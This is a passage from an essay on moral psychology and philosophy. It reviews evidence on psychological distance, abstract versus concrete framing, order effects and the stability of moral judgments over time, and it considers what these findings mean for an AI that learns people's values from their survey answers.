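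Both projects tested the theory's general claims, not only its claims about moral judgment, so they don't directly show that distance has no effect on moral answers. But according to the theory, distance changes moral judgments by making people think more abstractly. If distance barely affects how abstractly people think, there is little reason to expect it to change their moral judgments, and any such change probably needs another explanation.

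### Replies from the theory's defenders

A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to how the labs ran the experiments. It argues that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they were reading, translations changed the meaning of the materials, and the instructions were confusing or too weak to create a sense of distance. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also discusses problems of design and measurement, but focuses less on whether the theory has failed than on how researchers should revise theories as evidence accumulates.

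Some of the specific objections are fair. For example, the labs checked that the distant versions felt distant by asking people who had just taken part in one of the other three experiments. These people rated the distant versions as much further away, but their ratings don't show what the actual participants felt.

Other objections fit the data less well. About 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but the estimate for time was still 0.08 without them. The effects did not vary detectably with language, and they were no larger in labs where people rated the distant versions as especially distant. The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking, because scores in earlier tests changed a lot (d = 1.42) when researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely.

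The first reply also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood found one too (d = 0.28, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46) in a preregistered study of 485 students, reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* The students had to work out the date one day or one year ahead and then spend a full minute imagining their lives at that point. However, the paper also lists an unpublished study of 897 people that found an effect of 0.18 in the opposite direction.

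How far away an action is in time may slightly affect how people describe it when they concentrate on the date. People are unlikely to spend a minute imagining next year before answering a short moral hypothetical, and any effect on their moral judgment would probably be smaller than the effect on their descriptions.

### General questions and particular cases

The second claim doesn't depend on distance. In 2007, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a deterministic universe, in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked some participants whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Other participants read about a man in the same universe who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully morally responsible.

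Different people answered the two questions, but if the groups were alike, at least 58% of people (86 + 72 − 100) would reject full responsibility when asked the general question and accept it when asked about the murder. This doesn't violate description invariance, because the murder case adds information. But the two answers contradict each other, because if nobody in that universe can be fully responsible, the murderer can't be either.

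Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, discuss several results in which people judged differently depending on whether the wording was abstract or concrete. In one experiment, people read about Dennis, who has a neurological condition that would make anyone act as he does. They held him more responsible when the question said that the condition had caused him to rape women than when it said only that the condition had caused him to "behave in certain ways".

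The difference between abstract and concrete can be much smaller than that. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein had people play a game in which each player could keep some money or give it up to benefit the group. Players who had given up their money could then pay to punish one randomly selected player who had kept it. Some chose the punishment before the experimenters drew that player's number, and others chose it afterwards. Players learned nothing about the person from the number, but those who already had it chose significantly harsher punishments. A question-writer could easily make a change like this without noticing.

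### Explaining the abstract/concrete paradox

One explanation is that concrete wrongs provoke emotion, which makes people more inclined to blame. In another of Nichols and Knobe's experiments, 64% of participants thought a rapist in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible, compared with 23% for a tax cheat. Both questions described a particular man and a particular act, so concreteness alone can't explain the difference.

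Emotion may not be the full explanation either. Florian Cova and colleagues gave Nichols and Knobe's questions to patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. The patients answered much as healthy people did, although the emotional explanation predicts that their abstract and concrete answers would differ less.

Mandelbaum and Ripley suggest instead that people believe someone must be responsible whenever a norm is broken, and that a description of a murder triggers this belief while a general question about responsibility does not. This would explain why, in a study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, people held a man in a deterministic world more responsible for killing his wife than for giving money to an orphanage. It is less clear how the theory explains the punishment game, where the selected player had broken the same norm whether or not the experimenters had already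 drawn the number. It is also less clear why few people thought the tax cheat could be fully responsible, since he broke a norm too.

Some philosophers think the 86% who rejected responsibility when asked the abstract question had misunderstood determinism, and that a clearer description might change their answer. When asked about life in a deterministic universe, people say that a person's actions there would not depend on the person's beliefs and values. Most philosophers consider this a mistake, since beliefs and values could be among the causes that determine the actions. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, replies that people really hold this extreme view of determinism, so an experiment that removed it would measure their beliefs less accurately. An AI learning from these answers would likewise have to either correct what looks like a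 misunderstanding or record it as part of the person's outlook.

### Professional judges

Most people rarely think about determinism, so their answers might be unusually easy to change. Courts provide a more practical test, since a higher court sometimes decides whether a law is constitutional by considering a particular case and sometimes by considering the question in general terms.

Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, asked lay people and professional judges both abstract and concrete questions. Both groups sometimes reached one conclusion on the abstract issue and the opposite conclusion on the concrete case. This happened with broad principles, such as human dignity, and with narrow rules. Like the philosophers who judged trolley cases, the judges were not immune despite their professional experience.

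The difference was largest among people who scored high on empathy. This fits an emotional explanation better than the dementia results do. But the two studies used different questions, and the paradox may not have the same cause in every case, since people blame a murderer but may sympathize with a litigant.

Struchiner and colleagues also had participants evaluate both versions, either together or one after the other, to see whether they would still judge them differently. They found no consistent pattern. So an AI can't assume it knows whether people who notice the conflict will side with the principle or the case, and the rules for combining people's answers have to deal with the choice between the two.

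### Priming and framing

The how-and-why exercise is an example of priming, in which an earlier, apparently unrelated experience affects a later judgment. Priming experiments once suggested that holding a hot coffee, sitting at a dirty desk or seeing a picture of money could change how people think, including about moral questions. Psychologists often grouped these results with framing effects, as evidence that tiny influences easily change people's judgments.

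Knobe argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025) that this grouping was a mistake. Many famous priming effects have failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up, as the large replications of the disease problem show. An AI probably doesn't need to account for whether someone is sitting at a dirty desk, but it does need to account for the wording of its question. The failed replications are also a reason to be cautious about Gong and Medin's result, even though it recurred in Serbia.

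If priming doesn't work, we need an explanation of framing effects that doesn't assume judgments are easy to change. Knobe suggests that people have stable intuitions that contradict each other. In the disease problem, someone can feel that the sure option is right when the question mentions lives saved, that the gamble is right when it mentions deaths, and that the right answer can't depend on the wording. Knobe reports having all three intuitions at once and compares them to a visual illusion that persists even after we recognize it.

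This fits the abstract/concrete paradox well. Someone might consistently believe that determinism rules out responsibility and consistently blame the murderer, without noticing the conflict. It fits order effects less well, because the wording of Switch stays the same while people's ratings of it change.

If Knobe is right, repeating a question would not reveal the problem. An AI that asked only about general principles and one that asked only about particular cases could each get consistent answers and still learn opposite values.

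### Effects a designer should expect

Writers of moral hypotheticals can probably ignore whether an event happens tomorrow or next year, nearby or far away, if nothing else about the situation changes. Likelihood needs more care, because people can reasonably treat a stated probability as a fact of the case.

Whether a question is general or about a particular case probably matters much more. A question that describes a specific offender and a serious wrong will probably get a more punitive answer than a general question about the same kind of act. Most of the evidence concerns blame and punishment, so the effect on questions about rights or how to distribute benefits is harder to predict. The results on empathy suggest people would be more generous to the injured Neanderthal child than to Neanderthals in general, but that is a guess, and an AI would do better to ask both questions.

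## How often one person's answers change

In most of the experiments described so far, each group saw only one version of a question, so the results don't show how many people would have answered differently if they had seen another version. Anyone training an AI on individuals' answers needs to know that number as well as the average difference between groups.

### What a difference between groups leaves open

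Suppose that everyone answered both versions of a question. Let p₁ be the share who choose some option in one version, p₂ the share who choose it in the other, and b the share who choose it in both. Then p₁ − b choose it only in one version and p₂ − b only in the other, so

switchers = (p₁ − b) + (p₂ − b) = p₁ + p₂ − 2b

An experiment with separate groups estimates p₁ and p₂ but only sets limits on b. The value of b is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and at least p₁ + p₂ − 100% (or zero, if that is negative).

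In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure option when the question described lives saved, and 22% chose it when the question described deaths. If all of the 22% would have chosen it under either description, half of the people would switch. If none of them would, 94% would switch, with 72% moving in the usual direction and 22% in the opposite one. The true figure is probably much closer to 50%, since it is hard to see why a fifth of people would switch in the opposite direction, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

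| Question | One version | Other version | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, sure option | 72% | 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Invented example | 52% | 48% | 4% | 100% |
| Switch acceptable, before or after Push | 94% | 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Push acceptable, before or after Switch | 46% | 48% | 2% | 94% |

The last two rows use Lanteri's figures. The limits are narrow when nearly everyone agrees and very wide when opinion is evenly split, so a tiny difference between groups on a contested question is almost no evidence of how consistently individuals answer.

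### The dispute over the 80% figure

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects, in which he includes order effects, make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that this depends on how likely a different frame was to change someone's judgment, and estimated that likelihood from the difference between groups. In one experiment, 88% of people who saw the cases in one order thought that lying about a car's defect was worse when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger, compared with 66% of those who saw them in the opposite order. Demaree-Cotton inferred that order determined 22% of these judgments and did not affect the other 78%. Across a table of such results, an average of 80% of judgments were unaffected. This seemed to Demaree-Cotton good enough for provisional trust, especially since Sinnott-Armstrong's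 own example of an unacceptable chance of error was 45%.

The inference is correct if a frame only ever pushes people in one direction, which Demaree-Cotton assumes. Without that assumption, the difference between groups is only the minimum share of people who switched. In the car experiment, the true share could be from 22% to 46%. The assumption matters most where the groups hardly differed, because Demaree-Cotton suggests treating close to 100% of people in those cases as unmoved. In one such case, Lanteri's result for Push, up to 94% of people could have switched.

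McDonald and colleagues reject the inference for a similar reason. They point out that a difference between groups doesn't measure the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that it hides variation between people and between types of judgment. They conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. The criticism is right, but most of the experiments they pooled also used separate groups, so their average effect can't measure that chance either. Some of the same researchers had already made a related criticism of the philosopher Joshua May, who argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) disputed May's estimates and added that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were correct.

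In Lemli and Landy's medical programs, about 29% of students switched one way between choosing and matching and 17% switched the other way, so the two formats differed by only 12 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton's method would put the share of students who kept their answer at 88%, but 46% had changed it.

Even an accurate average doesn't show whose answers change. Demaree-Cotton notes that a 20% figure could mean everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time, and suspects the truth is in between. There is some evidence that people differ in how vulnerable they are. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (2022), Wyszynski and Diederich gave the same people many versions of the disease problem, varying the disease, the number of people affected, the probabilities and the time allowed. The size of the framing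 effect depended on people's thinking styles and attitudes to risk.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect by showing each person both versions. They conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can change how strongly people hold a verdict even if the verdict stays the same, so counting changed verdicts may miss some framing effects. Such changes in strength would matter for Armstrong's J, whose size is supposed to record strength.

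People sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. If we show people both versions without knowing how often this happens, we can't tell how many of the switches are due to the frame.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people's answers change, using six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The 288 participants, nearly all British, rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers kept the dilemmas in the same order and changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise.

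About half of the ratings changed at least slightly. An average of 14% of participants moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so many of the reversals were more than small shifts around the midpoint. The least stable dilemma, which closely resembles Switch, involved redirecting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Push was among the most stable, with 10% reversing. Question order also affects answers to Switch much more than answers to Push.

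The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic people, in a pattern close to what chance would produce. If every participant had the same independent 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% would never reverse, 40% would reverse once and 16% twice. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 16%, so some people were a little steadier than others.

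If people changed their minds for good reasons, perhaps after discussing the dilemmas with a friend, their new answers should have lasted. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked everyone back for a third round, which 241 people completed properly. Judgments that had reversed between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse again (odds ratio of about 5). Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People don't always know why they change their answers, but the repeated reversals are fairly good evidence that reasoned reconsideration wasn't the main cause.

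*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier thesis from the same project, compared sacrificial dilemmas with items from two standard questionnaires about moral values. The dilemma judgments were about as stable as the others. Sacrificial dilemmas are deliberately difficult, and Rehren had expected judgments about them to be less stable.

### Choosing a kidney recipient in ten sessions

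Asking someone the same question twice can show that their answer changed, but not which answer they usually give. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They were interested in AI systems that learn moral preferences from surveys, which usually ask each person a question only once.

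In each question, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in how long they would live after the transplant, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated pairs less noticeable.

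Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many missed sessions, so they analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. For each repeated pair, they defined stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more common choice. Someone who chose the same patient in eight sessions out of ten would score 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

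Three of the repeated pairs in each study had an obvious answer. For example, one patient would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week, while the other would gain 10 years, could not work and was morbidly obese. Nearly everyone chose the first patient, and individuals departed from their usual choice less than 1% of the time. Another pair split participants 53% to 47%. One patient would gain 10 years, was underweight, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but was obese, had no dependents and had waited three years. On this pair, individuals departed from their usual choice 14% of the time.

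Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time overall, though the rates for the individual pairs they describe in detail fall between 10% and 14%. Some people never changed their answers on these pairs, and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

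These percentages aren't directly comparable to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's reversals. Someone who gives their less common answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). After allowing for differences between people, I get an average of about 20%, which is at the top of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's range.

 

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, for instance an average of 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1. Slips are also unlikely, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The best predictor of changed answers was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score the patients.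 People were less stable when the two scores were close (r = 0.43). This is partly circular, since the weights came from the same answers, and someone who wavers between two patients will tend to have similar scores for both. Still, the result fits the longer response times.

Close choices are a particular problem for an AI learning a person's values, because they are the most informative about where that person draws the line. The person may also be indifferent between the options, so their answers could vary even if their attitude is stable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients affected by the choice would not be indifferent.

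The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 74%. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of the same simulated participant agreed on 88%. So more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would probably arise even if that person were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely.

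Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they made decisions between sessions. But the simulated participants never made a random choice, so a person with fixed priorities whose choices were partly random could produce the same gap. Either way, an AI that surveyed someone on Monday could build a noticeably different model from one that surveyed them on Tuesday. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no stake in the outcome, so doctors or patients might be more or less stable.

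### Random variation and systematic shifts

Random variation, or noise, is as likely to move an answer one way as the other, while a systematic shift moves answers in the same direction whenever the same wording, order or format recurs. Suppose someone's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one wording raises them by 1 point compared with another. If an AI collected 25 independent ratings under one wording, the standard error of their average would be 1/√25 = 0.2 points, but the gap between the wordings would still be a full point. More repetition would only make the AI surer of an answer that depends on the wording. This is why a systematic shift is useful to a question-writer who wants a particular result.

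The direction of the switches helps separate noise from a systematic shift. If the overall split stays the same, noise alone should produce roughly equal numbers of switches in each direction. By that test, Lemli and Landy's students showed a systematic shift on top of a lot of noise. A better experiment would also ask some people the identical question twice, to show how many would have switched anyway.

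Whether an influence averages out also depends on how the AI asks. In Armstrong's violin example, the price varies with the time of day. An AI that asked at random times would average over this variation, but one that always asked in the evening would get systematically shifted answers.

Averaging over many people doesn't fully correct for changes in individual answers, even when those changes are random. If 70% of people usually favour one patient, and everyone gives their less common answer 14% of the time, a single survey will find about 64% in favour. The same patient still wins, but the majority looks smaller than it is, and a larger sample won't correct this. Asking each person several times would reduce this error. Taking the majority of three independent answers would cut the chance of recording a person's less common answer from 14% to about 5%.

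Real answers are probably not independent, because answering one question can change a person's answer to the next. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again. In the first round, 62% of the pairs received two different ratings, though many of the differences were small. In the second round, people who again saw the cases one at a time fully resolved 38% of their inconsistencies, and people who saw each pair together resolved 52%.

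Chance alone would have removed some of those inconsistencies, but it would also have created new ones among the pairs that had been consistent. Total inconsistency fell, even among people who saw the cases separately. Participants seem to have adjusted their answers to fit together, so an AI that repeated its questions to remove noise would also change some of the judgments it was measuring.

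## Whether unstable answers can count as a person's values

If someone's answers change with the wording, an AI might conclude that those answers are poor evidence of what the person values. Philosophers have debated a similar conclusion for years, because many of them treat reactions to cases like Switch and Push as evidence about what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong makes the best-known argument against trusting these reactions. His argument is about moral truth rather than personal values, so it needs some changes before it applies to an AI that learns from people's answers.

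### The unreliability argument

Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Intuitionists have a good reason to want such beliefs, because if every belief needed support from another justified belief, the chain of support would never end. W. D. Ross, probably the most influential intuitionist, thought the chain could stop at basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. He believed that anyone who properly understands these duties can see that they are real.

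The argument against intuitionism has four premises:

1. People often give contrary answers to morally equivalent questions.
2. At most one of two contrary answers is correct.
3. So the process that produces the answers often makes mistakes.
4. If a process often makes mistakes, and people ought to know this, they are not justified in trusting its results without independent support.

If all four are true, people need independent support for their moral judgments, and intuitionism is false.

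To use this argument, a critic doesn't need to know the right answer to any moral question, only that two versions of a question are equivalent. As Demaree-Cotton explains, someone who thinks it is wrong to divert the trolley is committed to thinking it would still be wrong if the case were read out in a Scottish accent, because accents are morally irrelevant. The same goes for changing "kill" to "save" without changing the facts.

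Contradictions also set a minimum for how many answers are wrong. If a share s of people answer two equivalent questions differently, each of those people gives at least one wrong answer out of two, so at least s/2 of all the answers are wrong. In the disease problem, at least 50% of people would switch, so at least 25% of answers would be wrong. On average, 14% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their judgment of a dilemma within about a week, so at least 7% of those ratings were wrong. The true figures could be much higher, because people can also be consistently wrong.

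These rates are below the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong gave as an example of an unacceptable rate, but Thomas (2008) reports in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions* that Sinnott-Armstrong has also suggested a limit of only about 5% for moral beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong compares moral intuitions to a box of a hundred old thermometers, some of them broken. Once enough are broken, nobody should trust a reading without checking it. Thomas thinks the limit for thermometers might be around 15%, since a wrong temperature usually does little harm. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, agree that the limit depends on the stakes, and point out that moral mistakes can break up families and societies.

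Both the disease problem and the repeated dilemmas fail if the limit on contradictions is 5%, but a limit of 45% would not rule out either one on contradictions alone. We can't determine by experiment which limit is right.

### From moral judgments in general to a particular one

Even if many moral judgments are mistaken, a particular one might be safe from error. Sinnott-Armstrong's 2011 version of the argument, set out in detail in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann 2017), tries to answer this objection with an example about wine. If you buy a glass of wine in California and know only that 60% of the wine sold there is local, you should think there is a 60% chance that yours is local. If you then learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, you should lower your estimate a lot. A vague impression that it tastes Californian should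 make no difference unless you are an expert taster.

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks moral beliefs work the same way. In his view, an informed adult knows that many moral beliefs are false, and so should assign a high chance of error to each one unless there is evidence that it belongs to a more reliable group.

Hermann objects that people don't normally assign probabilities to beliefs like "killing an innocent person for fun is wrong", and that some moral beliefs aren't open to reasonable doubt. She adds that the experiments show at most what interferes with true belief, not how many moral beliefs are false. The s/2 calculation partly answers this last point, but only for the questions researchers asked, which tend to be hard. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, also thinks there is too little evidence to generalise from these cases to all moral intuitions.

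The kidney experiments support this objection, because people almost always made their usual choice unless the question was controversial. "Moral beliefs" therefore seems too broad a class, just as "wine sold in California" is too broad once you know which shop the wine came from.

*Do Psychological Defeaters Undermine Foundationalism in Moral Epistemology?* (Schwind, 2019) includes Russ Shafer-Landau, a prominent intuitionist, among the critics who question how widely the evidence applies, although this is not his main argument. He holds that an intuition is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a person could stop trusting their intuitions about difficult trolley cases and still trust the intuition that torturing someone for amusement is wrong.

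Sinnott-Armstrong replies that sorting beliefs into safe and unsafe classes takes evidence, and a belief that depends on such evidence has inferential support after all. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow disagree. Their argument resembles a standard example in which a factory visitor sees a widget that looks red, hears that red lamps are making everything look red, and then learns that this was untrue. The visitor's reason for thinking the widget is red is still that it looks red, and the later discovery only removed a doubt. Schwind thinks this argument works for weak doubts but not for credible ones, and that it is unclear which kind the framing experiments raise.

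An AI learning someone's values mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can look for independent support for the person's answers whether or not philosophers would call the result inferential. It does need to know which answers require that support, and the evidence suggests they are the answers to close and contested questions.

Mark van Roojen suggests a compromise in *Moral intuitionism, experiments and skeptical arguments* (2014). In Schwind's summary, a moral belief could be justified partly by its own plausibility and partly by how well it fits with other beliefs. On this view, framing effects would weaken an answer as evidence but not make it worthless, which seems about right for a single answer to a short hypothetical.

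### Whether the experiments measure moral judgment

Thomas raises a different objection to the argument. Wording may change what people believe about the facts of a case, such as the likely consequences, and their moral judgment may change as a result. If so, people could remove the inconsistency by correcting their factual beliefs, without needing independent support for their moral views. This is closely related to the objection that the two disease descriptions don't mean the same thing, and it has the same problem, since much of the effect remains when the descriptions are complete.

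Bedke raises the different problem that many studies measure how strongly people agree, not whether they agree. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's version of Switch, the average rating was +0.65 with the "save" wording and −0.78 with the "kill" wording, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those averages fall on opposite sides of zero, but neither is far from it. In other studies, someone could reliably approve of an act while varying in how much they approve. This may reassure a philosopher who only needs to know whether people approve, but it helps Armstrong's proposal less, because the proposal also depends on how strong each preference is.

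Intuitionists who follow Ross can also reply that most framing experiments don't test the beliefs he considered secure, because the experiments ask for overall verdicts on acts. Ross thought that only the considerations for or against an act were self-evident, and that people have to use their judgment when these conflict.

In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) ran experiments asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as that the death of an innocent bystander "counts against" pushing that person off the bridge. Changing the order of the trolley cases had little or no effect on their answers, as did making the agent "you" rather than someone called Abigail. But in one experiment only 72% agreed with the statement about the bystander, which is surprisingly low for a claim that is supposed to be self-evident.

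Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some participants had misread the question as asking whether pushing was wrong overall. He repeated two of the experiments and added versions designed to prevent this misreading. Agreement rose to about 90%, roughly the share of people who could work out from two comparisons which of three people was the smallest. The new wording again changed people's answers, but this time it clarified the question rather than restating it.

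This is encouraging for Armstrong, because his partial preferences, like Ross's considerations, concern one respect at a time. If people judge single respects consistently, most of the instability is probably in how they weigh one respect against another. An AI could then be fairly confident that a person cares about both the bystander and the five workers, but much less confident about how the person weighs them against each other, which it would still need to know to decide what to do.

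### Values that did not exist before the question

All of these replies assume that moral questions have correct answers, and Thomas points out that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument does too. Sinnott-Armstrong believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so in his view, if the same act seems right under one description and wrong under another, one of those reactions must be mistaken.

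The same argument could be applied to an AI that learns a particular person's values, with facts about the person replacing moral facts. A correct answer would then be one that matches a value the person already holds. This works for settled values, but if people construct a preference while answering, there may be no earlier value for the answer to match. Without one, there is no basis for the claim that at most one of two contrary answers is correct, or for the calculation that at least 25% of answers to the disease problem are wrong. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman similarly concluded that there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort, because people's preferences are about problems as described.

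Even so, a single answer isn't a safe basis for teaching an AI values. If a person chooses the sure option under one wording and gambles under another, whoever picks the wording also picks the value the AI learns. The person's answer might not be a mistake, but it partly reflects someone else's choice of wording.

### The ownership argument

We can restate the problem without assuming that there is a correct answer:

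1. A person's answer depends on some feature of the question, such as its wording, order or format. With a different feature, they would have answered differently.
2. If they knew this, they would disown the feature, meaning that they would say it should not have made a difference.
3. The question-writer chose the feature or left it to chance.
4. So the answer is partly the question-writer's work, and an AI that records it as the person's value gives the person too much credit for it.

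The first two premises are facts about the person, and an AI could test both. It could ask the question another way, then ask the person whether the difference between the two versions should matter. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes reliable moral judgments as sensitive only to factors that we endorse.

This standard is more flexible than description invariance. Someone who offers more for a violin because it is "handmade" may be glad that the word affected their offer. Someone who judges Switch more harshly after Push may say that Push taught them something. Neither would disown that influence, so the AI could accept both answers. But a Moral Machine user who had to choose between killing men and killing women would probably disown the two-option format, given how many people chose equal treatment when it was offered.

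Knowing why someone gave an answer doesn't tell us whether they would disown it. Tamara Horowitz argued that if people's shared reactions to certain thought experiments have a psychological explanation, those reactions can't support the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), van Roojen replied that she misunderstood how people reflect on their first reactions. Similarly, someone might learn why the word "die" makes them willing to gamble and still think the reaction is appropriate.

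The premise about disowning is the weakest, because a person's view of which features should matter is also an answer to a question. Nearly everyone will presumably say no if an AI asks whether wording should affect a decision about an epidemic, and yes if it asks whether the decision should take account of the 400 deaths. A question-writer who can influence the original answer might also be able to influence the answer about which features should matter.

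There are some signs that these second-level judgments are steadier. Judgments about moral relevance hardly changed in Andow's experiments, and the order of the cases did not change how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect in the larger of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies. But neither result directly concerns disowning. A direct test would show people their own conflicting answers and ask, in several wordings, whether the difference between the questions should matter.

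### Someone who keeps both answers

Suppose a woman sees both versions of the disease problem side by side. She agrees that they describe the same two programs but still prefers the sure option when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths.

Some people stand by conflicting answers even after seeing the conflict. *Choices, Values, and Frames*, a 1984 article by Kahneman and Tversky, describes respondents who were confronted with their conflicting answers. After rereading both problems, they still wanted to avoid the risk in one version and take it in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. Two of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their bets also stood by conflicting answers.

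What the AI should learn depends on whether the woman thinks the difference in wording should matter. If she says it should not, she rejects the wording as a reason to answer differently, but this doesn't show which answer to drop. The AI can record that she feels drawn both ways and wants to be consistent. If it recorded a preference for either program, it would be making a decision she has not made.

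If she says instead that the wording should matter, the ownership argument gives the AI no reason to reject either answer. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the best case for taking this response seriously in *Frame It Again* (2020) and later work. One of his examples is Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. But thinking of it as murder draws his attention to loyalty, while thinking of it as bravely taking the throne draws his attention to ambition, and both really move him. Bermúdez argues that preferences like these can be rational in someone who fully understands the situation.

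Bermúdez doesn't include the disease problem among his examples of rational framing. He thinks its wording prompts people to be cautious or to take a risk without revealing a new reason for either. Switch is a better fit, because "saving the five" and "killing the one" refer to different considerations, and both clearly matter. To use Bermúdez's defence, the woman would have to name a reason that she notices when she reads "die" but misses when she reads "saved". She might say that accepting 400 certain deaths feels like abandoning people, while guaranteeing 200 rescues feels like keeping faith with them. Some people would find that convincing, and others would think she had made it up afterwards.

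Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* notes that different phrasings may trigger different mental models of an issue, or different judgments within the same model. If "save" and "kill" trigger different models, a person has two partial preferences about two different things, and an AI can keep both and weigh them. If they trigger opposite judgments within the same model, the person has judged the same comparison both positively and negatively, and the AI has nothing to weigh except the wordings.

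In either case, Armstrong treats the contradictions as information. This is reasonable, since someone's responses to every wording reveal far more than a single answer. One worry is that people might answer at random and later invent reasons to defend those answers. Armstrong replies that the AI would predict most answers instead of asking for them, so the person would have no reason to defend those. But a predicted answer to a question about deaths still depends on whether the question uses the word "die". A complete record of how the woman responds to each wording would not show which response should decide the policy. To determine that, the AI would have to consult her meta-preferences, including her views about which features of a question should count.

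Bermúdez's defence also does little to reduce the question-writer's influence. Even if the woman stands by both answers, an AI given only one of them will learn only half of her view, and the question-writer's choice of wording determines which half.

### Looking for a preference without the frame

Another option is to work out what the woman would choose if wording had no effect on her. Economists who study imperfect decisions often do something like this, treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), arguing that it assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell.

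A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, the customer might still find whatever is at the front more appealing. So there need not be any error to correct, though an economist might say that the display interferes with the customer's true preference. Similarly, someone answering the disease problem can work out that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 deaths, but can't work out from good reasoning alone whether to gamble.

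The ownership argument avoids this criticism as long as we use it only to identify influences that a person rejects. It can't guarantee that a consistent preference will remain without those influences. For the woman who rejects the wording's influence, perhaps nothing will remain except a wish to save as many people as possible. An AI should then record that she has no settled preference between the two programs, which is less convenient than a number but more accurate.

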